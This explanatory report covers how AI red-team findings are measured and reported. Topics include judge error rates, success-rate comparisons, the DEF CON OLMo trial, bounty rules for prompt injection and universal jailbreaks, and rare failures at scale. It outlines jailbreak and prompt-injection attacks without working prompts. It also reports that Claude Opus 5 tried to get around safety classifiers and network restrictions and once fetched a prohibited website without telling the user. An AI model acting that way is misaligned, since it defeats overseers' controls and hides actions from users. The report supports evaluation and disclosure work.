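Human labels aren't a perfect reference either. A benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their own field. The developer held repeated training sessions with group discussion to make their labels more consistent.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers undesirable behaviour outside deliberate attacks, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of labels, and a model judge agreed with people on 86.7%. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found slightly more agreement between model judges and people (a kappa of 0.74 on final responses) than between people (0.68), though on a small sample of 80. A developer and a reporter could therefore disagree about one borderline output in ten without either being careless.

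A detailed written definition seems to help labellers agree. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) counts how often three labellers were not unanimous about what a user intended. For conversations about non-violent crime, three people disagreed 301 times per 1,000, and three models reading the same detailed definition disagreed 84 times. For harassment the figures were much closer, at 43 for people and 38 for models. Agreement doesn't show that the definition is good, because three models can apply a poor one consistently.

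### What does a success rate estimate?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often compare success rates without first settling what the rates measure. Their analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the usual treatment are alive after three years. Doctors use those figures to estimate survival among future patients. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be meaningless, however many patients took part.

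A success rate is also an estimate of an underlying probability. Three things define that probability, and together they make up what the paper calls a probabilistic threat model:

- The success criteria state exactly which outputs count. An expert ruling on the developer's policy would be close to the ideal, and the judge in the test is only an approximation of it.
- The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts are meant to represent.
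- The conditions are the constraints, resources and information that govern the attack, such as whether the attacker may change the sampling settings or develop the attack on another model.

The tester must also choose how to combine attempts, for example by counting a single try or the best of several.

Two rates must meet two conditions before anyone can draw a conclusion from the difference between them. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The comparison of 31% with 89% described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because it sets a single try against the best of 392. Comparisons across subjects can also fail to meet it, since a model may appear weaker on adult content than on crime only because the tester wrote easier requests about adult content.

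The second test, measurement validity, is whether each rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to estimate. Badly chosen prompts can make a rate invalid. An earlier study reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy and judged that compliance would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two. Many of the prompts only asked whether the model could do something, and a model can answer "yes" without doing it.

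A judge can also make results invalid. In another cited study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reversed the order of the two models.

Using the same judge for both models isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. On the first model's outputs, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable outputs, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. On the second model's outputs, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its outputs. In one real case, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm. *Skewed Score* (2025) provides statistical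 models for finding biases of this kind, such as a judge that favours longer answers or its own.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these conditions to testing that only aims to show that a failure exists, so a report with one bad output and no rate can ignore most of them. But a developer who reruns a reporter's prompt and gets a lower rate is making the kind of comparison they describe, and can't conclude much until both have used the same criterion, prompts and test conditions.

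### One try against the best of 49

Their main experiment separates the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of repeated attempts. They sent 100 harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct set to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. The study behind the 89% figure had concluded that some of its 49 sampling settings made the models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request under each of those settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

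For the 13B model, the chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% under every setting except the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. The 7B model's single-try rate rose more noticeably. Results differed little whether the judge itself picked the best of the 49 responses or labeled one picked by a separate scoring model.

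The two measures diverge because temperature changes how success is spread across requests. At low temperatures, many requests never succeed and others succeed almost every time. At higher temperatures, many of the likely successes become less likely, but more of the hopeless requests gain a small chance. An invented set of ten requests shows what this does:

| | Two of the requests succeed | Other eight succeed | Average for one try | At least one success in 49 tries |
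|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% of the time | Never | 20% | 20% of requests |
| High temperature | 80% of the time | 5% of the time | 20% | About 94% of requests |

The average chance on one try is identical, so reporting only that figure would miss the change. Reporting only the best of 49 could make the model seem almost five times as harmful as before. The number of successes for each request would show what happened.

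Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one when it checks 100 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the output that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

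### The arithmetic of judge error

Two numbers describe how a judge goes wrong. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The rate that the judge reports is then:

apparent rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate is 1%, the apparent rate is 1% + 99% × 5%, or about 6%. The reporter would overstate the failure rate about sixfold, and about five in six flagged outputs would be acceptable.

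The same 5% matters far less for a common failure. The table assumes a more realistic judge that catches 90% of failures:

| True rate | Apparent rate | Share of flagged outputs that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 10% | 14% | 67% |
| 40% | 39% | 92% |
| 70% | 65% | 98% |

When the true failure rate is 40%, the judge's false positives and missed failures almost cancel out. At 70%, the judge underestimates the rate. A judge that is accurate enough to measure a frequent failure may therefore be too inaccurate to measure a rare one.

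Measuring very rare failures requires an almost perfect judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, so about half of all detections are false. At those rates, a test with 10,000 outputs, such as the one by Angell and colleagues, would produce about 10 real failures and 10 false detections.

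A judge can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. With a judge like that, a measured failure rate near zero is very weak evidence that failures are rare. Twenty trials without a flagged failure would normally put the true rate below 14%, but if the judge flags only one failure in five, the true rate could be as high as 70%.

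### Can the reporter correct for judge error?

If the reporter knows both error rates, they can work backwards from the apparent rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a grader flags 13.5% of all outputs as failures, 5% of acceptable outputs and 90% of real failures, the estimated true failure rate is (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 10%.

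The reporter must estimate the judge's error rates by hand-labelling some outputs and comparing those labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Suppose a judge flags 70 of 100 outputs. On a separate hand-labelled sample, it catches 36 of 40 failures and wrongly flags 2 of 40 acceptable outputs. The corrected failure rate is 76%, and the paper's method gives an interval of about 63% to 92%. The ordinary interval for 70 in 100 is 60% to 78%, which is narrower only because it ignores the judge's mistakes.

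More trials wouldn't solve this. Even if the reporter ran unlimited trials and the judge still flagged 70% of outputs, the interval would be about 69% to 89%, because the judge's accuracy would still be estimated from only 80 hand-labelled outputs.

The correction can also fail outright:

- Small samples can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the formula to models that invent items when making recommendations. On one dataset, an error rate rested on only three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.
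- Weak judges make the result unstable. The formula divides by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If that difference is only 0.1, a one-point mistake in the false positive rate can move the answer by about ten points.
- Error rates may not carry over from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the same judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The difference was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting both with error rates from one model produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

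A reporter therefore shouldn't reuse a judge's published error rates. The hand-labelled outputs need to come from the system in the report, and preferably from the same kind of prompt.

### What should the report include?

A recipient can check the labels if the report states the criterion, names the judge and its version, and includes the raw outputs and a hand-labelled sample. In the DEF CON trial, participants couldn't label outputs in the submission system, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues call a labelling tool the "single most powerful potential addition" to the process. The automatic scorers they provided mostly caused confusion, and spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match the data.

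They also had to decide what counted as harm. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. A written criterion won't settle these disputes, but it lets the recipient see whether they disagree with the reporter about the rule or about a particular output.

In a test of 20 outputs, the reporter can read them all. The record below continues the invented Example Chat report, in which 8 of 20 outputs contained a bank-fraud email.

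| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | An output fails if it contains a message that impersonates a bank and asks for account details |
| Borderline cases | Warnings around the message don't excuse it; blanks for names don't either; general advice is acceptable |
| Policy violated | Example Chat's ban on helping with fraud |
| Judge | Two people, who labelled all 20 outputs separately |
| Agreement | 19 of 20; they counted the disputed output as acceptable |
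| Result | 8 failures in 20 |
| Model judge | None |
| Raw outputs | All 20, unedited, each with both labels |

If the reporter uses a model judge, the record also needs the judge's exact snapshot, full instructions and sampling settings, and any score above which an output counts as a failure. Zhang recommends publishing the judge model and its exact instructions, since even a rewording that seems harmless can change the rate. If the test covers several models, the record should list the judge's error rates separately for each, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) does.

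A recipient can relabel raw outputs without rerunning the model, which isn't possible with only a percentage. For example, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a safeguard, kept the responses and later rescored the main ones with three more judges. Its conclusions came from comparing the same prompts under the same judge, so differences in the judges' strictness didn't undermine them. However, the paper warns against comparing its absolute rates with those from studies that used another judge.

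For a larger test, the hand-labelled sample should include outputs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 59 of 1,000 outputs. The reporter reads all 59 and finds 9 real failures, then reads a random 100 of the other 941 and finds none. The true rate is at least 0.9%. Finding no failures in that sample of 100 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% among the outputs the judge passed, so the total could be nearly 4%. Whoever labels the outputs should do so before seeing the judge's verdicts, because knowing a verdict tends to bias people towards it.

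## When is one bad output enough, and when must a report show a pattern?

One bad output proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether similar requests also cause it. Recipients disagree about how much of this a reporter should have to show. The judges of the DEF CON trial in August 2024 had to decide this report by report, and they changed their rules on the first day, largely because so many participants reported single failures.

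### The DEF CON trial

AI Village, the group behind the trial, had already run a contest where participants looked for single examples of a model behaving badly. The group's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* argues that such examples can show testers where to look but aren't a proper evaluation. For 2024, the organisers wanted participants to measure flaws as a professional evaluator would.

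Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports on OLMo. Staff from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports as a vendor would. At first, they paid only for reports that convinced them to change the model card. By the end, they had awarded $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The organisers deliberately made the card easy to contradict. McGregor and colleagues call its claims "lofty and unachievable", and the card left out many details. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by the participant Colin Shea-Blymyer, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

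This claim allows for some failures, as a malware detector's promised miss rate does. Even if the model met the target exactly, a participant who tried 20 questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A report therefore had to show that the model answered more often than the card allowed.

#### How the judges graded reports

The judges graded each report on three points, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out:

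- Significance was about whether the report described a violation of the model card. The top grade went to violations that warranted a change to the card or the model.
- Consistency was about whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour, and whether the new outputs agreed with it. Participants did best to aim for "unknown", the grade for behaviour well outside the published tests.
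- Evidence was about how the participant had chosen the prompts, what they had done to them and how much data they had collected.

Anyone who contradicted a published result needed stronger proof. The card relied on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and OLMo had refused to help write malware in those tests. The judges would therefore examine the prompts and argument more closely than usual if a participant claimed that OLMo readily wrote malware. AI Village suggested testing a kind of cybercrime that HarmBench had missed, which would be easier.

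The judges sent most reports back at the first stage. McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. To save time, the judges made quick checks first and studied only the reports that passed. Most reports failed because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common problem was that the participant gave one example of a type of failure the judges already knew about, without showing that it was systematic.

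Before the event, AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had warned that the judges hoped for something like a string of text that consistently got a model to comply with many kinds of dangerous request, and weren't interested in a small collection of jailbreaks. But DEF CON attracts people from software security, where one working exploit is normally enough, and most of them had never had to build a statistical argument.

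#### $50 for a prompt, $500 for a pattern

After half a day, the judges raised the award for a report that changed the model card from $50 to $500. They also added a $50 award for one valid prompt that made the model violate its card. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, they then went back through every report and paid more than 20 awards, mostly for jailbreaks.

This created a new problem, because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks. At $50 each, 200 of them would have used up the prize fund. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, but a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a more general failure.

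To move from $50 to $500, a participant had to supply more varied prompts that together defined a category of failure, rather than just rerun the original prompt. The invented Example Chat report would probably have earned $50 under these rules, because its 8 bank-fraud emails came from 20 runs of a single prompt.

AI Village justified the difference with a calculation. If a model behaves well 99% of the time, a tester needs 100 attempts on average to find a failure. Finding one failure therefore takes more patience than insight, and the developer doesn't learn from it where the model is unusually dangerous.

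McGregor and colleagues still recommend some reward for single examples, with limits on how many a person can claim. Their main evidence is the experience of one participant.

### The security engineer and the policy researcher

The participant, whom McGregor and colleagues identify only as "the security engineer", began by submitting jailbreaks, each a single prompt that drew a harmful output. The judges rejected them, which frustrated him, but the new $50 tier gave him a reason to continue. He was frustrated again when the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

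After several conversations with the judges, he worked out how to show that the WildGuard filter failed systematically. This earned him two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He received $2,350 in total, so the other $350 could have come from seven of the $50 awards. McGregor and colleagues believe that he needed both the early payments and the stricter rule that followed, which is plausible, but they can't know what he would have done under different rules.

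Their other example, "the policy researcher", closely matches Shea-Blymyer's own account. Shea-Blymyer's first award was also for a jailbreak, after the judges suggested improvements and some statistics were added to the report. On the second day, an organiser explained how a flaw differed from a vulnerability, and Shea-Blymyer concluded that the target was the model card.

The card presented OLMo as suitable for a very wide range of uses and didn't mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer first got the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law, but somebody had to read every response closely to check that its legal claim was wrong. It was easier to ask about laws that didn't exist. When one prompt requested a summary of an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, OLMo wrote one and included a bill number. No such bill existed, so any summary had to be invented, and the judges could see the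 failure without being experts in Nevada law.

Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts of this kind, with the success rate of each. The judges liked the report but wanted 20 different prompts, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more about other fictional documents. The finished report won the prize for the best single submission. The judges added a warning to the card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

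Shea-Blymyer used only twenty prompts and chose them because they were likely to work, so they can't show how often OLMo gives false answers to ordinary legal questions. But the report didn't depend on that rate. It showed that the model readily gave legal advice, that the advice could be entirely made up, and that nothing on the card warned users about it. The consequences were also well known, because lawyers had already submitted court papers containing cases invented by ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

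The two participants needed different evidence. The card made specific claims about WildGuard, so the security engineer had to show that the filter failed more widely than those claims allowed. For legal advice, there was no published result to overturn. The Allen Institute had ruled out this use in another document, but the participants hadn't seen it.

### Why might a recipient require a pattern?

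A report may need to show a pattern mainly because a single failure, like one email missed by a spam filter, may be part of an error rate that everyone already accepts. Cattell and colleagues call such failures one-off errors and distinguish them from systematic errors, which come from problems such as biased training data.

A few failures can also be a selected sample. Suppose a developer states that its image generator shows men and women as doctors in realistic proportions. A reporter could make the generator look biased by submitting ten pictures of male doctors and leaving out ten of women. Cattell and colleagues propose a process in which the developer could accept that the ten submitted pictures are real and still reject the report on statistical grounds, or ask for more data.

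A pattern is also more useful to developers fixing the problem. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with model safety. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If a developer blocked one answer that cited a fabricated statute, the model could still invent other laws. From twenty such answers, the developer could identify a type of request to warn about or train the model to refuse.

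### When is one output enough?

Cattell and colleagues accept that developers will find some outputs intolerable even if they occur only once. Their process lets a reporter submit a single sample, and their template has a place to state whether the error is one-off or systematic. A developer can therefore start work on a serious case without first deciding how common it is.

One bad output can be enough when it leaks private data. Suppose an assistant shows one user another customer's home address. If the developer can match the address to its records, that output proves the system can expose private data. Asking the reporter for 50 more trials would add little evidence and might expose more customers.

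The match is essential because language models can also invent convincing addresses. Without it, the reporter may have found a fabrication, a different and often less urgent flaw. For this kind of claim, checking one output carefully is more useful than collecting many unchecked ones.

How much evidence a report needs also depends on what the developer promised. One sample model card statement by Cattell and colleagues describes an image generator whose pictures are safe for work, safe for children and free of demographic bias. One obscene picture disproves the first two promises, because they allow no exceptions. Disproving the third requires a large set of pictures, since no single picture can show that a generator favours one group.

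One output can also be enough when the harm has already happened. A court can establish that a lawyer cited a case invented by a chatbot without knowing how often the chatbot invents cases. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such an event is an expected result of the known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem. The event alone isn't enough to tell, but it is a good reason to investigate.

The disagreement is partly about what the evidence is for. The DEF CON judges were deciding whether to pay someone and rewrite a public document. A developer deciding whether to look into a possible data leak can reasonably act on less evidence, because ignoring a real leak does far more harm than spending an hour on a false alarm.

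### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI has since reversed part of its 2023 position. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. One category covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent may then follow them and, for example, send the attacker the user's private messages.

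To qualify in this category, the attack must "reliably hijack" the victim's agent, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule is unusually precise and gives reporters a target. It also makes a sensible allowance for varying output, since an attack can fail half the time and still count as reliable.

The announcement leaves several things open that could decide whether a report qualifies:

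- OpenAI gives no number of trials. One success in two attempts and 50 in 100 both meet the wording, although one in two is very weak evidence of a rate near 50%.
- It doesn't define the configuration. An agent may behave differently depending on the product, the user's request and whether the user has to approve each action.
- It doesn't state who runs the trials. The reporter might measure 60% and OpenAI's own staff 40%, and the announcement doesn't explain whose figure would count.
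- It doesn't define a success for an attack that gets only part of the way. An agent might write the email to the attacker and then stop to ask the user for permission to send it.

The user's request could matter as much as the number of trials. Suppose a reporter runs 20 tests on a web page that contains a hidden instruction. In ten runs, the user asks the agent to summarise the page, and the attack succeeds eight times. In the other ten, the user asks only for a shop's opening hours, and the attack succeeds twice. The success rate is 80% for the first request, 20% for the second and 50% overall. The same attack could therefore be well above, well below or exactly at a 50% threshold, depending on which runs the reporter includes.

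#### What the rule excludes

An injection that works 10% of the time doesn't meet the threshold, even though an attacker could place it where thousands of agents would read it. OpenAI's separate category for other harmful actions by its agents sets no minimum success rate but requires "plausible and material harm". That category is for actions not already listed, so it may not help someone whose injection succeeds too rarely.

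Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It handles some of the more dangerous kinds through private campaigns, and it may still reward an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A jailbreak that fits neither description can't be reported through this programme, however often it works.

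The percentage applies only to hijacking. The programme also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and the announcement gives no minimum rate for these, so one verified output might be enough. Frequency could still affect the payment. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme's rules offer up to $7,500 for "consistently reproducible" high-severity issues if the report also recommends clear steps to address them.

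#### Has the rule changed?

There is no sign that OpenAI has changed the 50% wording, which also appears in a later copy of the announcement. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI changed its separate security bounty in November 2026, and high-quality reports now earn a multiple of the basic reward. OpenAI explained that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker can exploit it. Pogorelec doesn't mention the safety programme. The safety programme's detailed rules are on Bugcrowd, however, where OpenAI could change them without editing the announcement.

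### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Other programmes test whether one attack works on many requests. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, mainly ones involving biological and chemical weapons.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, participants could use any technique to try to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail.

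Anthropic then opened a public challenge on a demonstration version of the system on 3 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the aim as finding a single input that consistently got past the defences. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and HackerOne reports that four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another used a jailbreak that the organisers considered borderline universal, and the other two combined several jailbreaks. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in filters that the company hadn't yet released.

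OpenAI used a similar test in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answered could win $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* later raised the top reward to $50,000 and limited testing to GPT-5.6 after 27 July 2026.

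These rules set a numerical requirement for generality, much as the 50% rule does for frequency, but they don't guarantee that a winning prompt is reliable. Suppose a prompt works on any given question half the time, and each question is an independent trial. It has about a 3% chance of clearing five questions in one attempt, but a slightly better than even chance of doing so at least once in 22 attempts. With ten questions, it would need about 710 attempts to have the same chance, so the longer list gave better protection against lucky wins.

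The questions may not be independent, since a model that has answered one dangerous question may be more willing to answer the next. The remedy in either case is to run the winning prompt again, including on questions the participant hasn't seen. Participants in the Anthropic study could see all ten questions as they worked.

Outsiders can't easily find out how strictly OpenAI checks a claimed win, because participants in the GPT-5.5 programme have to keep their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings confidential. Secrecy makes sense when the subject is biological weapons, but it stops other reporters from studying a successful submission to learn what convinced the judges.

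### Google, Microsoft and 0DIN

Microsoft has judged prompt injections by what they achieve rather than how often they work. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues noted that Microsoft's AI bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. Under that rule, an injection that exposed another customer's data was in scope even if it usually failed, while one that affected only the attacker's own session was out of scope however reliably it worked. The rule suits data leaks well, but a reporter would still have to show that the data was real. Microsoft may have revised the rule since then.

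Cattell and colleagues also praised Google for stating clearly which AI problems its bounty covered, but scope rules don't specify how much evidence a report needs. None of the forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, including those of Google and Mozilla's 0DIN, appears to prompt for a number of trials. The person handling the report therefore has to decide whether one example is enough, and two people at the same company could decide differently.

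### Transluce's split between vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, addresses the question from the reporter's side. Its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* divides the group's findings into two categories and treats them differently.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious users must also be able to exploit it to cause harm soon, and a specific technical fix must be feasible. Most are conventional security problems, but the category also includes a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a longer delay.

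A behavioural flaw is a broader problem with how a model acts. Transluce's examples include flattering users, deceiving them and responding badly to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. For example, if nobody yet knows how to fix the behaviour, a private warning may achieve little, but publication could help people choose a safer product.

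The word "reproducible" appears in the definition of a vulnerability but not of a behavioural flaw, even though behavioural flaws usually need more evidence of a pattern. One flattering reply could be an accident, or the user might have asked for encouragement. To show that a model habitually flatters people, a tester needs many conversations and some idea of how often an acceptable model would do the same. Transluce promises to try to give developers representative and reproducible examples of both kinds of problem, but sets no minimum number or rate for either.

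The policy is mainly about who should be told first, so it doesn't need an exact threshold, but it would be hard to apply to an intermittent data leak. A leak that appears once in 200 attempts is plainly undesirable and may have a simple fix, but it is unclear whether Transluce would call it reproducible. It would be safer to treat the leak as a vulnerability as soon as somebody has confirmed it once, since advance warning takes little effort and could protect users.

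### What evidence does each claim need?

Many of these rules suit different claims, so a reporter should begin by deciding which claim to make. Four cover most reports:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What falls short | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: the system can do this | One logged output that the recipient can verify | An output that might be fabricated or misread | The $50 award at DEF CON |
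| Frequent: this input often causes it | Repeated runs of the same input in a stated configuration, with every run counted | A single success, or one run each of several inputs | OpenAI's 50% rule |
| General: requests of this kind cause it | Many different inputs from a defined class, with a result for each | Any number of runs of one input | The $500 award at DEF CON; bounties for universal jailbreaks |
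| Worse than documented: it happens more than the developer states | An unbiased sample of the inputs the statement covers, judged by the developer's criterion | Failures without a total, or inputs chosen because they fail | The DEF CON rule on contradicting published tests |

Proving one of these claims doesn't necessarily prove another. A jailbreak can be general without being frequent if it works on every kind of harmful request but only one time in ten. A single prompt can fail every time even if nearly identical prompts never do.

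The Example Chat report can support some of these claims. One verified email is enough to show that the product can write a bank-fraud message. The 8 failures in 20 runs show that this prompt causes the failure fairly often, although that rate is below a 50% threshold. The runs provide almost no evidence about other requests for fraudulent emails. To cover those, the reporter would need to test varied requests, perhaps for different banks, languages and kinds of deception, and give the result for each.

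Suppose Example Chat's developer had also promised that the product would refuse 95% of requests for help with fraud. The reporter's 40% failure rate would not show that this promise was broken, because the promise covers fraud requests in general and the reporter tested only one. The product could answer that request 40% of the time and still refuse 95% of fraud requests overall.

Contradicting such a promise can take many tests when the gap is small. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a model card should change if a model that supposedly refuses 95% of toxic questions refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people. Even if the true rate were 90%, a reporter would need about 200 different questions to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that it was below 95%. The developer would then have to decide whether the promise applied to the average for all groups or to each group separately. If it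 applied only to the average, the reporter would have found a real difference between groups without proving that the card was wrong.

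## How serious is a flaw that appears only rarely?

A flaw that appears once in a million conversations can do more harm than one that appears in 40% of trials, if far more people run into it. Its seriousness depends on the rate per trial, the exposure (how many such trials people will run in real use) and the harm each failure causes. The first two give the expected number of failures:

expected failures = rate per trial × exposure

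Suppose the invented Example Chat handles a billion conversations a month, and one in ten million contains the bank-fraud prompt. At a 40% rate, the product writes about 40 fraudulent emails in those 100 conversations. Suppose it also gives a wrong dose for a common medicine in one of every million conversations of any kind, or 1,000 times a month. The second flaw has a rate 400,000 times lower but produces 25 times as many failures.

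Which flaw is worse also depends on how much harm each could do. A criminal might send one of the emails to thousands of people. Pharmacists might catch most of the wrong doses, but a single one they miss could kill someone.

The rate and the exposure must refer to the same kind of trial. Multiplying the 40% rate for that prompt by all billion conversations would give 400 million fraudulent emails, which is far too high because almost nobody sends the prompt.

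Reporting forms tend to merge these quantities. Prevalence, as Longpre and colleagues defined it for their survey, combines exposure with rate, so a flaw that affects every user 1% of the time could get the same rating as one that affects 1% of users every time. The second flaw might be a failure in one language, and the developer would look for its cause in a different place than for the first. Severity is defined by potential damage or risk, and "risk" usually includes likelihood already.

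### Small rates at large scale

The "best of K" formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, also gives the chance of at least one failure in K independent ordinary uses, where p is the failure rate. At a 1% rate, the chance is 63% over 100 uses. It is about 63% for any small rate when the number of uses is one divided by that rate.

| Rate per trial | At least one failure in 100 uses | In 10,000 uses | In 1 million uses | Expected failures in 1 billion uses |
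|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |

Ordinary testing can't rule out the rates in the bottom row. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 million runs without the flaw appearing to show that its rate is below one in a million.

Developers find some rare failures by monitoring real use. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5 before releasing the model in 2026, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, or fewer than 100 per million.

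A developer couldn't judge the harm from that percentage alone, because the cases behind it were quite different. In one, an early version tried to reach the web from a closed environment and failed. In another, a nearly finished version fetched a website in a way its instructions clearly prohibited, and didn't tell the user.

### Accidents and attacks

For an accidental failure, the exposure is ordinary use. Someone who gets a wrong dose doesn't keep asking until the product gives another one.

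Exposure to an attack depends on how many targets there are and how many times the attacker can try each one. A person who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden question can ask it hundreds of times, so even a 1% success rate may be enough.

An attacker who hides instructions on a web page may get only one attempt at each visitor's agent, but many agents may visit. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect to hijack 20 of them. The 0.2% success rate is far below the 50% that OpenAI's bounty requires for such attacks.

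Some attackers can retry more easily than others. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target's system is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A jailbreaker sees each result at once and can try again in a new chat. Someone attacking an agent by email may not see why an attempt failed, and each failure leaves a suspicious message in the victim's inbox. A report on an attack should therefore explain how a failed attempt would set the attacker back and who would notice it.

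### Do repeated attacks succeed more often?

Repeated attempts raise an attack's chance of success in every published test described here. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each test, the agent had an ordinary task and came across malicious instructions in the data it was reading. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack.

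The five tasks also differed in harm. One made the agent send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another made it copy the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI argues that a developer should take a task like the second seriously even when its success rate is low. The 57% average does not show how the tasks differed in success rate or harm.

More recent models have much lower rates on a single attempt, but the rates still climb with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen. In 2026, Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models with up to 15 attempts.

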